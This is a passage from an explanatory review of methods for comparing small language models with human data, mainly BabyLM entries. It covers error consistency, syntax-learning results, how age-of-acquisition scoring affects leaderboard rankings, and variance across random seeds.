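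The paper also points out that with so little text, a model's probabilities depend mostly on its design, training procedure and random starting weights. A good fit to reading times is then weak evidence about the effect of the text, unless there are separate reasons to think people share those features.

Human data can also understate what people know. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* notes that children don't reliably give correct answers on the wug test until first grade, although they have learned the plural rule by the age of two. If a model matched the wug scores of four-year-olds, the match might therefore reflect the difficulty of the task more than the children's knowledge of plurals.

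The paper favors evidence from children's everyday speech. Under Roger Brown's 1973 criterion, a child has acquired a form once they use it correctly in at least 90% of the places where adult grammar requires it. The paper also counts errors such as "goed" as signs that a child has learned a rule. Researchers could apply both standards to text that a small model generates.

### Different processes with the same output

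Two clocks can have identical faces and show the same time, although one runs on cogs and the other on a microchip. Guest and Martin use this example to explain multiple realizability, the philosophical term for different mechanisms producing the same behaviour. Someone who had opened only the digital clock would be wrong to assume that the other also contains a microchip.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) applies this point to language models, using an example from Rosa Cao of Stanford in which two students pass an exam, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating.

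The boxes test has the same problem, so Tang and colleagues needed probes and new questions to find out how models reached their correct answers.

Multiple realizability, the idea that a mind could run on different hardware, does not make this kind of investigation pointless. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) rejects the inference, drawn by some philosophers, that researchers can therefore study a mind without studying the brain or network behind it.

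### Why matching errors is stronger evidence

Suppose the majority answer among people is right on 70 of 100 questions, and a model also gets 70 right. The equal scores are weak evidence that the model resembles people, because there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to get 30 of the 100 questions wrong. Whether the model misses the same questions as people is much more informative.

Two systems that are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated errors will agree on about 58% of the questions, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Error consistency measures the agreement beyond that level:

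error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means that the errors fall on exactly the same questions, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong for both people and model | 25 | 5 |
| Right for both people and model | 65 | 45 |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 50% |
| Error consistency | 0.76 | −0.19 |

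Model A mostly fails the same questions as people do. A model that works very differently could easily score 70%, but it would rarely fail 25 of the 30 questions that people fail. The overlap could still come from something that affects any reader, such as long stories being harder. Error consistency also has its own noise ceiling, because people do not make the same mistakes every time.

Small models look much less human when researchers examine where they fail. People make more mistakes as stories become more complex, whereas Bylinina's models did worst on the box questions that require only copying. Calculating error consistency for the boxes test would require human answers to the same questions, which Kim and Schuster did not collect.

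### What comparisons can do without proving likeness

Researchers can accept most of these objections and still defend comparisons with human data, because some uses of the comparisons do not require a model to work like a person.

The main defence of comparing models with people is that it can rule theories out. If a theory implies that a model's numbers will match people's and they do not, then the theory or some other assumption behind the test is false. This argument, called modus tollens, is valid, and *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* recommends it for negative results. In the garden-path experiments, it gave grounds for rejecting the combination of surprisal theory and GPT-2's probabilities, although a supporter of the theory can still argue that the probabilities are at fault.

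Comparisons with human data can also show that something is possible. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, call models that show this proofs of concept. An example would be a network that learned English syntax, without built-in constraints, from text containing about as many words as a child hears.

Other uses depend on models being similar to people. Bazin and colleagues quote the organisers of the first BabyLM Challenge, who expected experiments on models to apply to people more often as the differences between them shrank. For example, a researcher can withhold all child-directed speech from a model, which can't be done with a child, but the result would be informative about children only if the two learn in similar ways.

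Guest and Martin recommend first proposing what mechanism people use, then building a model of it and testing the proposal by how well the model fits human data. Most BabyLM entries start instead from a method that might raise scores.

### A review of models as learners of syntax

In a September 2026 review, Bazin and colleagues asked whether small language models have shown that a learner can acquire syntax without built-in constraints on grammar. They compared the best models from the first three BabyLM challenges and several related studies.

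None of the models trained on up to 100 million words consistently reached human level. GPT-BERT scored highest on BLiMP, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Bazin and colleagues set the human level at about 90%, roughly what one person scores, while the combined judgement of 20 people reaches 96%.

Models did worse on the rarer constructions central to the debate about innate constraints. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of such constructions and was barely above chance at forming questions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the "is" of the main clause to the front, not the first "is" in the sentence. Models trained on conversations with children tended to follow rules based on word order instead of sentence structure.

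Bazin and colleagues conclude that these results do not refute the argument for innate constraints, although some psycholinguists and philosophers have used the challenge to do so. They add that the results do not prove the argument either, since a better network might succeed where these failed.

The review's other main conclusion, that these networks and children probably work differently as learners, is less secure. The review argues that if the networks learned as children do, more child-like input should make a difference. It found no consistent effect of the proportion of child-directed speech, or of transcribed speech in general, on grammar scores. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either child conversation or Wikipedia scored the same on BLiMP, and the 2025 winner for language tasks in the Strict-Small track used no child-directed speech.

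The argument assumes that children depend on this kind of input, which is debatable. Bazin and colleagues cite research on Tsimane children in Bolivia, who hear very little child-directed speech. They reply that nearly all of a child's input is speech of some kind, so the share of speech should matter at least somewhat. But they ran no experiments, and most of their comparisons are between studies that used different networks, corpora and tests, which could hide a modest effect.

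The review also found that masked models score higher on grammar than next-word models. Unlike a reader, masked models can use the words ahead, and they do not generate sentences as a speaker does. Grammar tests therefore favour models that are less natural stand-ins for people.

### Do the tests agree with one another?

If all the tests measured the same kind of similarity to people, a model that did well on one would usually do well on the others. Charpentier and colleagues found a positive correlation between the 2025 average scores for human likeness and for language tasks in every track except Strict-Small. In the multimodal track, the correlation is based on one entry and two baselines.

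| Strict-Small model, 2025 | Human likeness | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MoEP | 31.5 | 53.2 |
| AMLM-Hard | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay | 8.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-BERT, mainly masked, scored as a masked model | 9.5 | 57.3 |
| The same GPT-BERT, scored as a next-word model | 18.9 | 54.0 |

MoEP, which combines several specialised sub-networks, won the award for human likeness. AMLM-Hard-Decay, Edman and Fraser's entry, won for language tasks. It and a close variant, AMLM-Hard, scored almost the same on language tasks, but their human-likeness scores differed by 18 points. Both GPT-BERT rows describe the same trained network, so changing how the software calculates probabilities was enough to double its human-likeness score.

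In the organisers' results table, the correlation between the two averages is −0.41 across the 11 Strict-Small rows, including the baselines, and 0.49 across the 11 Strict rows. With so few rows, unrelated scores would give a correlation between about −0.6 and 0.6 in 95% of cases, and several rows are the same network scored in two ways. These figures therefore cannot establish that the two averages rise together in Strict and move in opposite directions in Strict-Small.

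The clearest disagreement between entity-tracking and reading-time results is in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*. Its best dialogue model for entity tracking beat the interaction baseline by 8 points on that test, but scored lower on eye-tracking data (3.73 against 9.08) and self-paced reading (1.30 against 3.5). Because an untrained network can do well on entity tracking, the gain there does not make up for the loss on reading.

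The paper also reports that the dialogue models did much worse than the baseline on invented adjectives, but the 0.45 for its base model and the 38.5 for the baseline are probably on different scales. If both were correlations multiplied by 100, the base model's correlation would be 0.0045, and all seven dialogue models would fall between 0.0001 and 0.0055. With 200 adjectives, chance alone would normally produce correlations much further from zero. If 0.45 is a plain correlation, the base model did slightly better than the baseline, whose correlation is 0.385.

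Tests of different abilities do not have to agree. But if they do not, the average depends on which tests the organisers include.

### Age of acquisition and the human-likeness average

Age of acquisition makes up half of the 2026 human-likeness score. *Baby Scale* (2026) defines a word's age of acquisition as the age at which researchers expect 50% of children to know it. The data come from checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. A regression gives the probability that a child says the word at each age, and the age of acquisition is minus the intercept divided by the slope. With an intercept of −6 and a slope of 0.3 per month, the age of acquisition is 20 months.

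The BabyLM software estimates when a model learned each word, using a method that Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen published in 2022. It measures the word's surprisal in sentences from web pages at each checkpoint, fits an S-shaped curve to the results, and derives the estimate from the curve. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the ages at which children learn the words, multiplied by 100.

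Yang and colleagues describe two rules that make this score jump. The software returns zero if fewer than three words have a usable curve or if the correlation is not statistically significant at the 10% level, so a score of zero does not mean that the model learned no words. With 10 usable words, a correlation has to be above 0.55 or below −0.55 to count, and with 100 words the limit is about ±0.17. A small change in a model can therefore move its score from 0 to a large positive or negative number.

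In the dialogue study, only one to five words had usable curves, and the models scored either 0 or between −77 and −80.

Yang and colleagues list ten leading Strict-Small entries from the public leaderboard on 8 September 2026. Nine scored exactly 0 on age of acquisition, and the tenth, BabySteps, scored −15.10. BabySteps had the highest average on language tasks, 53.59, but ranked eighth of the ten overall, with 40.86. It would have ranked first, with 42.54, if its correlation had been weak enough for the software to return zero.

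Bylinina's models benefited from the same test. These are her leaderboard results as of 19 July 2026.

| Model | Human likeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.61 | 37.91 |
| With picture-based starting representations | 7.74 | 39.63 |
| With generated pictures for more words | 12.19 | 40.62 |

The last model had the highest human-likeness score on the leaderboard. Bylinina cautions that age of acquisition largely drives these figures, and the scores support this. The best reading score in the September list is 8.20, so an average of 12.19 requires an age-of-acquisition score of about 16 or more.

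The overall score is the average of nine results, two of which make up human likeness. The rise in human likeness from 0.61 to 12.19 therefore accounts for 2.57 of the 2.71 points gained overall. On the seven language tasks, the last model was better than the text-only model by only about 0.2 points on average.

The final step in the table is especially hard to interpret as greater likeness to children. Bylinina generated pictures for 1,155 more words, but the resulting representations were nearly identical. Over three training runs, adding them did not consistently improve results on the two tests of object properties, where she expected it to help. Yet the submitted model, from one of those runs, scored 4.45 points higher on human likeness. Such a gain could come from a change in which words had usable curves.

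The score also doesn't measure how quickly learning proceeds. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), the odds that a child says a word grow as a power of the child's age. With an exponent of 3, doubling the age multiplies the odds by 8. The paper calculates a comparable exponent for language models from how steeply a word's surprisal falls as the training text grows, and reports that learning accelerates in children but not in models. A model could learn words in the same order as children, and so get a high correlation, while learning them at a very different pace.

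### Random seeds and rankings

Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting weights. A number called the seed determines these choices, so training the same design with another seed produces a somewhat different model.

Bylinina trained her text-only model and one of her picture-based models with three seeds each. Pictures improved the COMPS score with every seed, by 1.46, 1.05 and 0.77 points. On BLiMP, its supplement, EWoK and entity tracking, the effect was positive with some seeds and negative with others. A researcher who ran only one seed could have reported that pictures help with grammar or that they harm it, depending on the seed.

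Leaderboard entries are often closer together than such differences. Yang and colleagues list eight entries from other participants with overall scores between 40.67 and 41.80, and two of them are only 0.01 apart. When Yang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning for the (Super)GLUE tasks with another seed, the score of one of their models changed by 0.37, which moves the overall score by 0.04, four times the gap between those two entries.

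Their second model took first place with 42.25, compared with 42.02 for their first. About three-quarters of the improvement came from GlobalPIQA, where the score rose by 1.485 points, or three more correct answers out of 203.

Yang and colleagues trained the second model with two seeds, and the overall scores differed by less than 0.02. But both runs continued from the same finished model and covered only the last 3.7 million of about 90 million words of training. The small difference is therefore weak evidence of how much the score would vary if the whole training were repeated.

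Using the same random seed does not guarantee a fair comparison either. One of their experiments tested whether one type of training text helped one network design more than another. The two networks had 140 blocks of weights in common, but 53 of these started with different values because the programs drew random numbers in a different order. After the researchers copied the starting weights across, the estimated difference in benefit changed from −0.69 to 0.07.

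Variation between runs also lowers the noise ceiling for any single model. Suppose the human data have a reliability of 0.36 and the surprisals of two runs of the same design correlate at 0.81. The highest correlation one run could be expected to reach is then √(0.36 × 0.81) = 0.54, compared with √0.36 = 0.6 if runs did not vary. Averaging the surprisals over several runs would bring the limit back towards 0.6.
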